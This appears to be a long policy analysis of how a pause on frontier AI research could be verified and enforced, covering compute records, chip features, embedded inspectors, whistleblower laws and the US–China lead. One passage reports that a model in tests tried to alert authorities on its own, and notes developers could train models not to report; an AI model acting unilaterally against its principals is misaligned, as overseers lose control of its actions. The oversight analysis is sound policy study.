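Distinguishing training from inference is already inadequate for detecting AI-driven research, because a research agent is a model running inference. A chip running an agent that designs experiments can look the same as one running an agent that writes software for a customer. A verifier needs the text the agent reads and writes, or the customer records, to tell them apart.

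A government could also slow training by limiting the speed of the links between groups of chips. Sending 200 gigabytes over a link of one gigabit a second takes about 27 minutes, whereas a normal training step takes roughly one second. Answers to customers would still arrive almost immediately. In 2024, researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, described a "fixed set" design in which chips could communicate at high speed only within a predetermined group. In an existing data centre, inspectors could restrict the network equipment instead.

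This limit would hinder large training runs but not experiments that fit inside one group. It would also weaken as researchers found ways to train with less communication. To detect training spread over several secret sites, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes inspections at random or when a country has suspicions, because evidence at one site could lead to the others. MIRI, which supports a pause, thinks the paper's combined methods would make such an operation very unlikely to succeed.

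### Features built into chips

New chips could include some of these checks. A chip might keep a record that its owner could not alter, confirm what software it had run, or stop working unless a regulator renewed its licence. Such a licence would also help enforce a pause, because the regulator could decline to renew it.

The most ambitious plans, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, aim to let a chip prove that it has not performed certain kinds of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as early-stage designs. Even if engineers finished them soon, manufacturers could not add new security hardware to chips already in data centres. A pause that began in 2027 would have to rely mostly on company records, inspections and external sensors.

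### Checking a halt, a cap and a waiting period

How much checking an order needs depends on what it still allows.

| | Total halt | 15% cap on research compute | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must find out | Whether each job served a real customer or had an exemption | How much compute went to capabilities research | Which model did each research job |
| What it means if a sensor detects training | Probably a violation | Little, because some training is legal | Little, because training may continue |
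| What a 6% error could hide, with a million chips | 60,000 chips doing research instead of none | 210,000 doing research instead of 150,000 | 60,000 running the new model for research |

If a government ordered developers to switch off their chips, a power meter might be enough to check that they had complied. Lifland thinks almost any less extreme policy needs verified compute records.

The same error weakens a total halt more than a cap. In Greenblatt's formula, with research labour unchanged, an extra 60,000 chips would raise research under the cap from 52% of its old speed to 61%. Under the halt, 60,000 chips would let research run at 34% of its old speed instead of stopping. If AI had supplied all the labour, research under the halt would run at about 9%. The formula is unreliable for cuts this large, but a halt would clearly need a smaller error than a cap. Auditors might also make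 smaller errors under a halt, since they would have fewer categories to distinguish.

Power readings are unlikely to help enforce a waiting period, because two models of the same size can use about the same power. An auditor could instead check the fingerprint of the model that each research job used, then rerun some of the work to see whether that model produces the same output. Lifland points out that the auditor also has to make sure the company isn't getting research help from the customer version of its new model.

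### The Institute for Progress plan

IFP wants the United States to develop this equipment before deciding whether to restrict research. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would lead an AI Verification Consortium jointly with industry. The consortium would build and deploy prototypes, set up test hardware for government, companies and nonprofits, and run prize competitions funded by philanthropists. It would also coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

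IFP proposes that the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, fund further research. Under its proposal, intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign countries' compute without their help, and the United States would use its talks with China to prepare joint verification measures. IFP also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work.

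More test hardware would fill a gap in the recent studies. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single H200 hosted by Amodo Design, and so did Kimpson. In their datacentre study, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that they had planned to measure training on many chips with an external meter but lacked the hardware. A verifiable data centre could let researchers combine chip counts, power readings, network records and company logs, then ask a separate team to try to hide work from them. The test would produce a measured error rate to compare with Larsen and Dean's 6%.

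The plan could be worthwhile even without a pause, because cloud companies might use the same tools to find stolen accounts or customers doing forbidden work. If a government didn't start building these tools until it wanted a pause, the first version of the order would have to use less reliable checks.

### What could still escape

Unregistered chips would not appear in the accounts. Sales records, electricity use and inspections could reveal them, although inspectors may not be able to reach chips in other countries. A registry is least reliable for chips that companies bought before it existed.

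A developer could also use outside compute by renting chips or buying access to another company's model. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist conclude that cloud providers could probably detect customers who split or modify their work to avoid regulation. Rahman and Tajdari add that detection depends on whether each provider can recognise training on its own chips. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies state in every disclosure that they are not doing research on outside compute, which would at least make a lie easier to punish.

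Mislabelled work is the hardest to find with hardware. A sensor could correctly report that a chip was running inference, and the log could record the right model and number of tokens, even if the stated purpose was false. Some business customers have contracts that forbid the developer from keeping their text, so an auditor may be unable to check what the model did for them. For the developer's own projects, the auditor would have to read the code and talk to the people who wrote it.

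## Inspectors inside companies and staff who report violations

A company's employees may know that its compute log lists a false reason for a job. They may hear a manager ask for experiments to continue under another name, or notice that nobody has cancelled the plans for the next training run. A government enforcing a pause could place inspectors inside the company and protect employees who report violations.

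Suppose a group of pretraining researchers moves to the customer support department soon after a pause begins. The group logs its work as testing customer software, but its agents are actually comparing ways to order training data. An inspector who could read the group's code and messages would find the plan the agents were following, and could ask the researchers separately what they were working on.

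### What Amodei and Khanna propose

In September Amodei called for every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. In November he included embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation, and Lifland supports making them compulsory.

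The auditors in Khanna's bill would report directly to the new federal agency, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026). This suits a pause better than relying on private evaluators, because an agency can act on findings that a private evaluator could only publish.

Anthropic already has a version of on-site inspection. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in agreed sensitive categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

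These terms are better than the old ones, which let Anthropic block publication altogether. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the company's August report for METR, was written under the old terms, though Anthropic made no redactions. Under the newer terms, Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment of research speed to avoid helping other developers, but METR could still disagree in public. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

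An inspector enforcing a pause should send the full findings to the regulator and redact only the public version. Federal employees who leak trade secrets can already go to prison, which gives companies some protection. A private inspector would need a similar legal duty to protect trade secrets.

### Access, pay and independence

Companies have used the word "embedded" loosely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but writes that the agreements fall short of employee-level access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose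 AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

A pause order should therefore list what inspectors may see and do. They would need at least access to every team's code, messages and job records, the right to attend planning meetings, and the right to interview staff without a manager present. Testing finished models isn't enough. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Most forbidden research would also take place before there was a finished model to test.

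Making evaluators financially independent is harder. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is also the largest customer for Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better, and plans to publish a proposal on government support by 15 December.

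*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff and has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at these companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. A law could fix the problem of revocable authority by making access compulsory. The social ties would be harder to avoid, because most people who understand frontier research have worked with somebody at a frontier developer.

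### Lessons from nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, where 500 to 800 people typically work. It moves inspectors to another post within seven years so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff. Plant owners pay for most of the inspection program through fees, but the inspectors work for the NRC and cannot own shares in the companies they inspect.

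Two inspectors were not enough to prevent serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick. Rust and acid deposits had been visible during a shutdown in 2000, and NRC inspectors at the plant had access to a report about them but did not follow up. In late 2001 NRC staff prepared an order to close the plant for checks, then let it keep running until February, partly because of the cost to its owner. The owner later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had lied to the NRC, and paid $28 million.

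Large banks have far more inspectors. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase had more than 100 resident examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. That was about one for every 2,500 employees, far fewer per employee than at a nuclear plant. None was stationed in the bank's chief investment office, where traders lost at least $6.2 billion that year on a bet on corporate debt. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the office's results out of regular reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had not pressed for them.

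The banking failure is especially relevant to a pause because, if inspectors sat only with declared research teams, a company could move its secret project to customer support, as in the example above. Inspectors need to be able to visit any team without notice. Davis-Besse shows the need for expertise and authority, because inspectors had evidence in front of them and the agency hesitated even when it suspected a problem. An AI inspector should be able to order a suspicious job to stop for a day or two while the regulator decides what to do.

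Six inspectors might be enough to investigate tips and check a sample of projects, but they could not follow everything at a company where agents run thousands of experiments. A regulator might want 20 or 30 at each large developer, including several who had trained frontier models. Congress lets bank regulators pay more than the usual federal scale, and the AI regulator would probably need the same freedom to hire people with that experience. The OCC covers its costs by charging banks fees. Similar fees on developers could pay for the inspectors without letting any company choose or dismiss its own. Inspectors might still go easy on a company they hoped to join. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have examined, and the order could copy that rule.

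### Legal protection for people who report

Inspectors will miss things that employees know. The laws below would protect some employees who report covert continuation, in which a company secretly carries on paused research.

| Law | Status | Whom it protects | Would it cover a report of covert continuation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Sometimes |
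| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Employees in any job | Yes, if the research broke the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nobody, since it has no whistleblower section | No, but New York's general whistleblower law would |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors and former staff | Only if the research also broke EU law |
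| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in the US Congress | Employees and contractors | Yes, if the research broke federal law |

SB 53 is poorly suited to protecting staff who report violations of a pause. It protects reports that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Secret experiments on how to order training documents might break a pause without coming near that standard. SB 53 also protects reports that the company has violated SB 53 itself, for example by lying about whether it follows its published safety framework. If the pause order required developers to write the pause into that framework, more reports would qualify. But a pretraining engineer might not count as a covered employee, despite being more likely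 than a risk assessor to see the forbidden work.

California's general law would help that engineer more. It protects an employee who reports a reasonably suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency or a manager. New York's equivalent also covers contractors and violations of administrative orders, though it often requires people to try telling their employer first. Each law mainly helps people who work in that state.

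In Europe, the AI Act's research exemption could be an obstacle. A researcher in Paris who reported a breach of an American pause would have no EU violation to cite unless the secret work also broke a European rule.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people anywhere in the United States who report violations of federal law during AI development or who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to waive these rights. Like the pause bills, it will lapse if this Congress ends without passing it.

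All of these laws protect people mainly when they go to a government or use a channel inside the company. An existing federal law also lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation. An embedded inspector from a private nonprofit might fit none of these categories. The pause order should therefore name the inspectors as people to whom staff may legally report. Otherwise, an employee could lose protection by reporting a violation to an inspector.

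### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 involved contact of this kind. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October it said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

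The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) likewise describes a disagreement over how staff may work with outside evaluators.

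The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what staff send to outsiders, even outsiders it has invited in. The three also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because other employees can't see the investigation and know only that colleagues who dealt with an evaluator lost their jobs.

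A pause order could reduce this uncertainty by specifying what staff may share with inspectors and by requiring a company to show the regulator its evidence before dismissing anyone who has recently spoken to an inspector. The evidence requirement would be an unusual restriction on employers, and companies would worry about staff using it to avoid discipline for real leaks.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

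Suppose that *n* people know about a secret project and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| People who know | Each has a 2% chance of reporting | Each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% |
| 50 | 64% | over 99% |

The 2% chance that each insider reports is an assumption, but the number of insiders matters a lot at any plausible value. At 2%, a company with 50 insiders would have a 64% chance of getting caught, even if nearly all of them stayed silent. With five insiders, each would have to be about nine times as likely to report to give the same chance.

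Research agents make a secret project less likely to be reported because fewer people need to work on it. If five people directing agents can do what once took 50 researchers and engineers, the chance of a report falls from 64% to 10%. The company could also choose those five for their loyalty. The AI Futures Project thinks that harsh penalties, interviews and whistleblower protection might together be enough to verify how a company uses its compute, although it would prefer to have auditors inside too. The case for auditors grows stronger as the number of insiders shrinks. If an inspector had an independent 30% chance of finding the five-person project, the chance of exposure would rise from 10% to 37%.

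A longer pause also gives people more chances to report. If the 2% were each person's monthly chance of reporting, five people would have a 70% chance of exposing the project within a year. The 70% is probably too high, because somebody who has stayed silent for six months is probably less willing to talk than a new recruit.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Colleagues share a culture, own stock in the same company and hear about the same dismissals. Suppose that nine times out of ten everybody is too afraid to report, and that otherwise each person has a 20% chance of reporting. Each person's average chance is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 50 insiders reports is only 10%, about the same as with five independent insiders. In that case, reducing the shared fear would help more than increasing the number of people who know.

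AI agents might report violations too. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert the authorities when tests gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing and told it to act boldly. But 10,000 copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so they would not be independent checks on the developer. The developer could also train the model not to report, or give each copy too small a part of the project to recognise what the project is.

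### Logging and penalties

Research done by agents is harder for a company to hide in one respect, because people have to give agents instructions. Fifty researchers could agree on a plan over lunch and leave no record, but someone has to type or speak an agent's task, and the agent's work can generate thousands of pages of text. The order should require developers to keep those instructions, link each one to a named person and store a copy where the company cannot alter it. Khanna's criminal penalty for disabling logs would then protect evidence that used to come from human witnesses. Inspectors could search the logs for research disguised as something else, then ask the named person about it.

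A low chance of detection also requires larger penalties. Suppose secret research is worth $100 million to a company. A fine makes the research unprofitable on average only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds $100 million. With a 64% chance, a fine of about $157 million is enough, but with a 10% chance, it has to be about $1 billion.

A company might accept even that for a lead worth far more, so drafters could also make executives personally responsible. Since 2002 the heads of US public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and can face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. Executives at AI companies could similarly have to certify every quarter, after proper enquiries, that no paused research was continuing. This would make it harder for them to claim they didn't know about a five-person project inside their own company.

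Severe personal penalties can backfire, however, because they give everyone who has worked on a secret project a reason to keep quiet. US competition authorities deal with the same problem in price-fixing cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. A pause regulator could offer immunity to the first person who reported a secret project, perhaps excluding whoever had ordered it. It could also pay a reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives qualifying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. At that rate, someone whose report led to a $1 billion fine would receive at least $100 million, enough to compensate most engineers for losing their job and shares.

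## Research that continues elsewhere

A pause order binds only the companies it covers, so others could continue the same research by renting the paused developers' models, using open-weight models, or working at companies too small for the order to cover or in countries that have not paused. If they caught up quickly, the paused companies would lose their lead and the world would gain little time.

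### Customers of the paused developers

Most proposals let developers keep serving finished models, so customers could continue using the best public models as research agents. If developers had to devote all their compute to customers, those agents would probably become cheaper. Customers would still need their own chips for experiments.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much rented agents would speed up a company's research. A company with a tenth of a frontier developer's research labour and compute would progress at 10% of the developer's speed. If it rented enough agents to match the developer's labour, it would reach about 35%. The formula may not hold for such a large difference, and the agents would be expensive, but a well-funded company could speed up its research a lot this way.

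An order could require developers to refuse requests for help with capabilities research. They already check requests for misuse, but most AI research is ordinary programming. A request for faster matrix multiplication might come from an AI company or a video game studio, and a customer could split a project into harmless-looking pieces.

Checking the customers would be easier. A developer could ask its largest customers who owns them and how many chips they control, then refuse those that train general-purpose models. Anthropic already restricts sales to companies under Chinese control. But determined customers can get around such rules. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers use thousands of fake accounts to collect the output of American models.

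### Users of open-weight models

The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found in April that this lag had stayed roughly constant. About a year ago, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months on average and Chinese models by seven. These figures compare published models, so they leave out any better models that developers use only internally.

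Running an open-weight model takes few chips. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, uses 37 billion parameters to process each token, which takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. A thousand agents each writing 50 tokens a second would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which 37 chips could supply if each performed 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Agents also read a lot of text, so the number of chips needed might be several times higher. Even then, a small company could afford enough chips for the agents, and would run short of chips for experiments first.

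Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. An order could forbid American companies to release new parameters and cloud companies to host certain models, but the hosting rule wouldn't stop people who run models on their own chips. A limit on compute for experiments, no matter which model directs them, would restrict these users more.

### Smaller American companies

A company could still do serious research while keeping its training runs below the order's threshold. If the order covered only training runs of 10²⁵ operations or more, 10,000 H100-class chips running at 40% of their maximum speed would take about a month to reach the threshold. A company with that many chips could train a model just below the threshold every month, or spend the whole year on experiments.

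The pause would also help these companies grow. Paused developers would give up some rented chips, which could then become cheaper, and some of their researchers would look for jobs where they could continue their work. A paused developer might encourage its staff to found a new company and plan to buy it after the pause.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups are advancing AI, and concludes that no pause could cover them all. A pause probably couldn't cover all small discoveries, since many need only a few chips. But few of these groups have nearly enough compute to build a frontier model.

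An order could apply to anyone who uses more than a certain number of chip-hours a year for capabilities research, whatever their revenue. It would have to count related companies' use together and require cloud providers to report large customers. A low limit would cover more research, but it would also cover universities and ordinary businesses, leaving inspectors less time for the companies most likely to build a dangerous model.

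### Developers in other countries

China has the strongest AI developers outside the United States, but far less compute than the United States has. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of total compute capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a ratio of about nine to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives ten to one and rising.

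Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, and that China will probably still rely on some smuggling. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cited an analysis projecting that Huawei will supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries' data centres.

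Despite this shortage, Chinese models are not far behind. Amodei has written that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, and the AI Futures Project puts the lead at about 4 to 8 months. Training a frontier model takes only a fraction of an American developer's compute, so a Chinese company can concentrate its chips on one good model. According to RAND, the shortage hurts China more by limiting how many approaches its companies can try and how many people they can offer AI to.

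An American order could cover American companies' research abroad, but it could not stop Chinese companies from continuing theirs. The government could tighten export controls and prevent Chinese developers from renting American chips in other countries. But it would face more pressure to loosen these restrictions, because chipmakers that lost orders at home would want to sell to China. The Sanders construction bill addresses this by limiting chip exports.

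### How companies with less compute keep up

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considers three ways companies could make up for such a gap.

Developers elsewhere could discover better methods. DeepSeek has done this several times, and a shortage of chips gives researchers a good reason to try risky ideas that might save compute. But finding better methods takes many experiments, and some discoveries help more in larger training runs. American companies can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies will find new methods faster, and points out that OpenAI and Google developed many of the biggest advances, including the transformer and reasoning models.

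Followers could copy methods from the leaders. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several competitors built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of its highly speculative estimate for o1. However, the leaders can copy too, especially from open-weight models. A follower that learned a method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would advance in that time.

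Distillation probably helps followers most. A company can send a competitor's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, avoiding some of the trial and error that produced them. This doesn't have to take much data. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

How much a model can learn from distillation depends partly on its size. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from R1 scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than on unfamiliar work, and companies still need their own reinforcement learning to develop broad reasoning skills. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it.

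### Whether a halt would slow the followers

Developers who are behind learn from the leaders' models and methods, so they would eventually have little left to copy if the leaders halted. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, even though it is now only 4 to 8 months behind. That implies Chinese developers would progress at 33% to 67% of their normal speed on average.

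Estimates based on compute are similar. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 25 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If distillation made a further, one-time cut by a factor of three, the company would need 13 months. Frontier developers produce many of those better methods, so pausing them might slow this progress. But the followers would also acquire more chips, which would shorten the time needed.

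*America First* similarly argues that pacing American developers would probably slow open-weight models elsewhere too. It cites a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of what made Moonshot's latest model so good, though it is unclear how confident Leech is in the estimate.

The slowdown would not begin immediately. A Chinese company could spend the first months of the halt distilling the best American models on sale, and would slow down only as its own model approached them in capability. If a paused developer released a better model that it had finished before the halt, followers could distill that one too. A government worried about this could forbid such releases or limit how much text a single customer may collect from a model.

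### What a six-month halt would do to a lead

Measure the lead in months of progress at the followers' normal speed, and assume that the leader makes no progress during the halt. Then:

lead left = original lead − (length of halt × followers' speed)

If the leader is 9 months ahead and halts for 6 months while followers move at 80% of normal speed, the followers gain 4.8 months and the lead shrinks to 4.2 months.

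| Followers' speed | Left of a 9-month lead | Left of a 4-month lead | Halt that would use up a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120% | 1.8 months | −3.2 months | 7.5 months |
| 100% | 3.0 months | −2.0 months | 9 months |
| 80% | 4.2 months | −0.8 months | 11 months |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 1.0 month | 18 months |
| 33% | 7.0 months | 2.0 months | 27 months |

A negative number means the followers have taken the lead. They might exceed their normal speed if their government responded to the pause by giving them more money and chips, or if researchers whose work was paused moved abroad.

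The size of the original lead matters at least as much as the followers' speed, and nobody outside the companies knows it precisely. Published models can be a poor guide to it because either side may have better ones in private. The leader might also regain some ground after the halt with the chips and ideas it had accumulated.

The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. It would have to act early, because a new training run can take months. If it had a nine-month lead and its followers advanced at 80% of its pace before the halt, it would have to end the halt after seven and a half months to keep three months of that lead. It would also need to know how good China's unpublished models were.

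Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's parameters or a developer's methods, and frontier developers are not on course to prevent theft by a foreign government. If developers used a slowdown to improve security, the United States could end up with a larger lead than it would by racing.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack, of the research group Forethought, argues that the United States can accept pacing because its most important advantage is in compute. Parrack considers a lead of a few months in research less valuable than a lead of several years in chips, and assumes that pacing is good for safety and that people continue to use AI in the meantime.

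One leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research gives almost the same answer. The American developer could therefore match the Chinese developer's research speed with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security.

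The United States could also put far more AI to work. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies in its economy and armed forces. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. Parrack suggests that each frontier developer could match China's research separately. If three did, the United States would still have 15 times as much left.

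Pacing might not slow a developer down much. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A more careful developer could avoid some of those delays, though it is hard to know how many.

This is a better argument for a compute cap than for a halt, because a developer that does no research gets no research advantage from having more chips. Under the 15% cap discussed earlier, research would run at 23% to 52% of its previous speed, depending on how much of the labour AI supplied. If the American developer was originally 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, the cap would reduce it to between 44% and 99% of the counterpart's speed, so it would roughly keep its lead at best and gradually lose it at worst.

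One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute when American companies could not. If five American companies shared their country's compute equally and China put all of its compute into one project, each American company would have 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project. By Gan's rule, each company would do research about 34% faster than the project, so a 15% cap would put it behind even in the best case. The government could let American companies work together, but Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination would need its legal support.

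The second objection is that export controls might fail. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less certain about the years after that. This favours a slowdown soon, while the controls still work, and makes a long one riskier. The third objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. A cap carries less of this risk than a halt because research teams and training systems keep working under a cap, so developers could speed up again quickly.

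Leicht argues that halting and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. This criticism is strongest against a halt in only one country. In the 80% example, American developers would restart with less than half their original lead. The halt could still be worthwhile if those developers had become much safer in the meantime or if China had agreed to stop too.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in models would produce military domination. Factories, energy and alliances matter too. If a few months' lead matters less than Amodei fears, a temporary halt is less risky for the United States. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

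### Whether only an international halt would work

The AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing can gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI's help. Amodei thinks one extra year would greatly reduce the risk, and anyone who agrees has less reason to seek a treaty.

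Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking to coordinate with China on safety. He has praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. Anthropic argued in May that the two countries are most likely to cooperate on safety if the United States protects its compute advantage. China might instead see an offer to cooperate on those terms as a request to accept permanent second place.

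One Chinese view comes from researchers at Fudan University, who do not speak for the government. Responding to Anthropic's June proposal for a conditional pause, they said they think major states see rapid AI progress as essential to national security and will not restrict themselves voluntarily. They also argue that developers could train models secretly in private data centres, and that several generations of models could appear while diplomats negotiated.

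The Fudan researchers are also suspicious of Anthropic's motives. The company published its proposal three days after filing confidentially to sell shares, and it had reportedly sent engineers to help the NSA design hacking operations. A mandatory pause would address part of this criticism by binding Anthropic along with its American competitors. The researchers write that company initiatives are unlikely to work unless states enforce them. But an American law would not show Chinese officials that the US government had stopped its own secret research.

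The AI Futures Project is more hopeful that China would join, since the Chinese government also wants AI development to be safe. An American pause might lead China to adopt similar rules even without a treaty. If China did not, the United States would at least have gained experience running a pause.

A treaty between two countries would need stricter checks than a domestic order, because a government can hide chips and tamper with equipment more easily than a company can. Both countries would also have to accept the same inspectors. With the right equipment, they could block research while letting data centres keep serving customers. The AI Futures Project warns that each country might otherwise have to switch off most of its AI chips.
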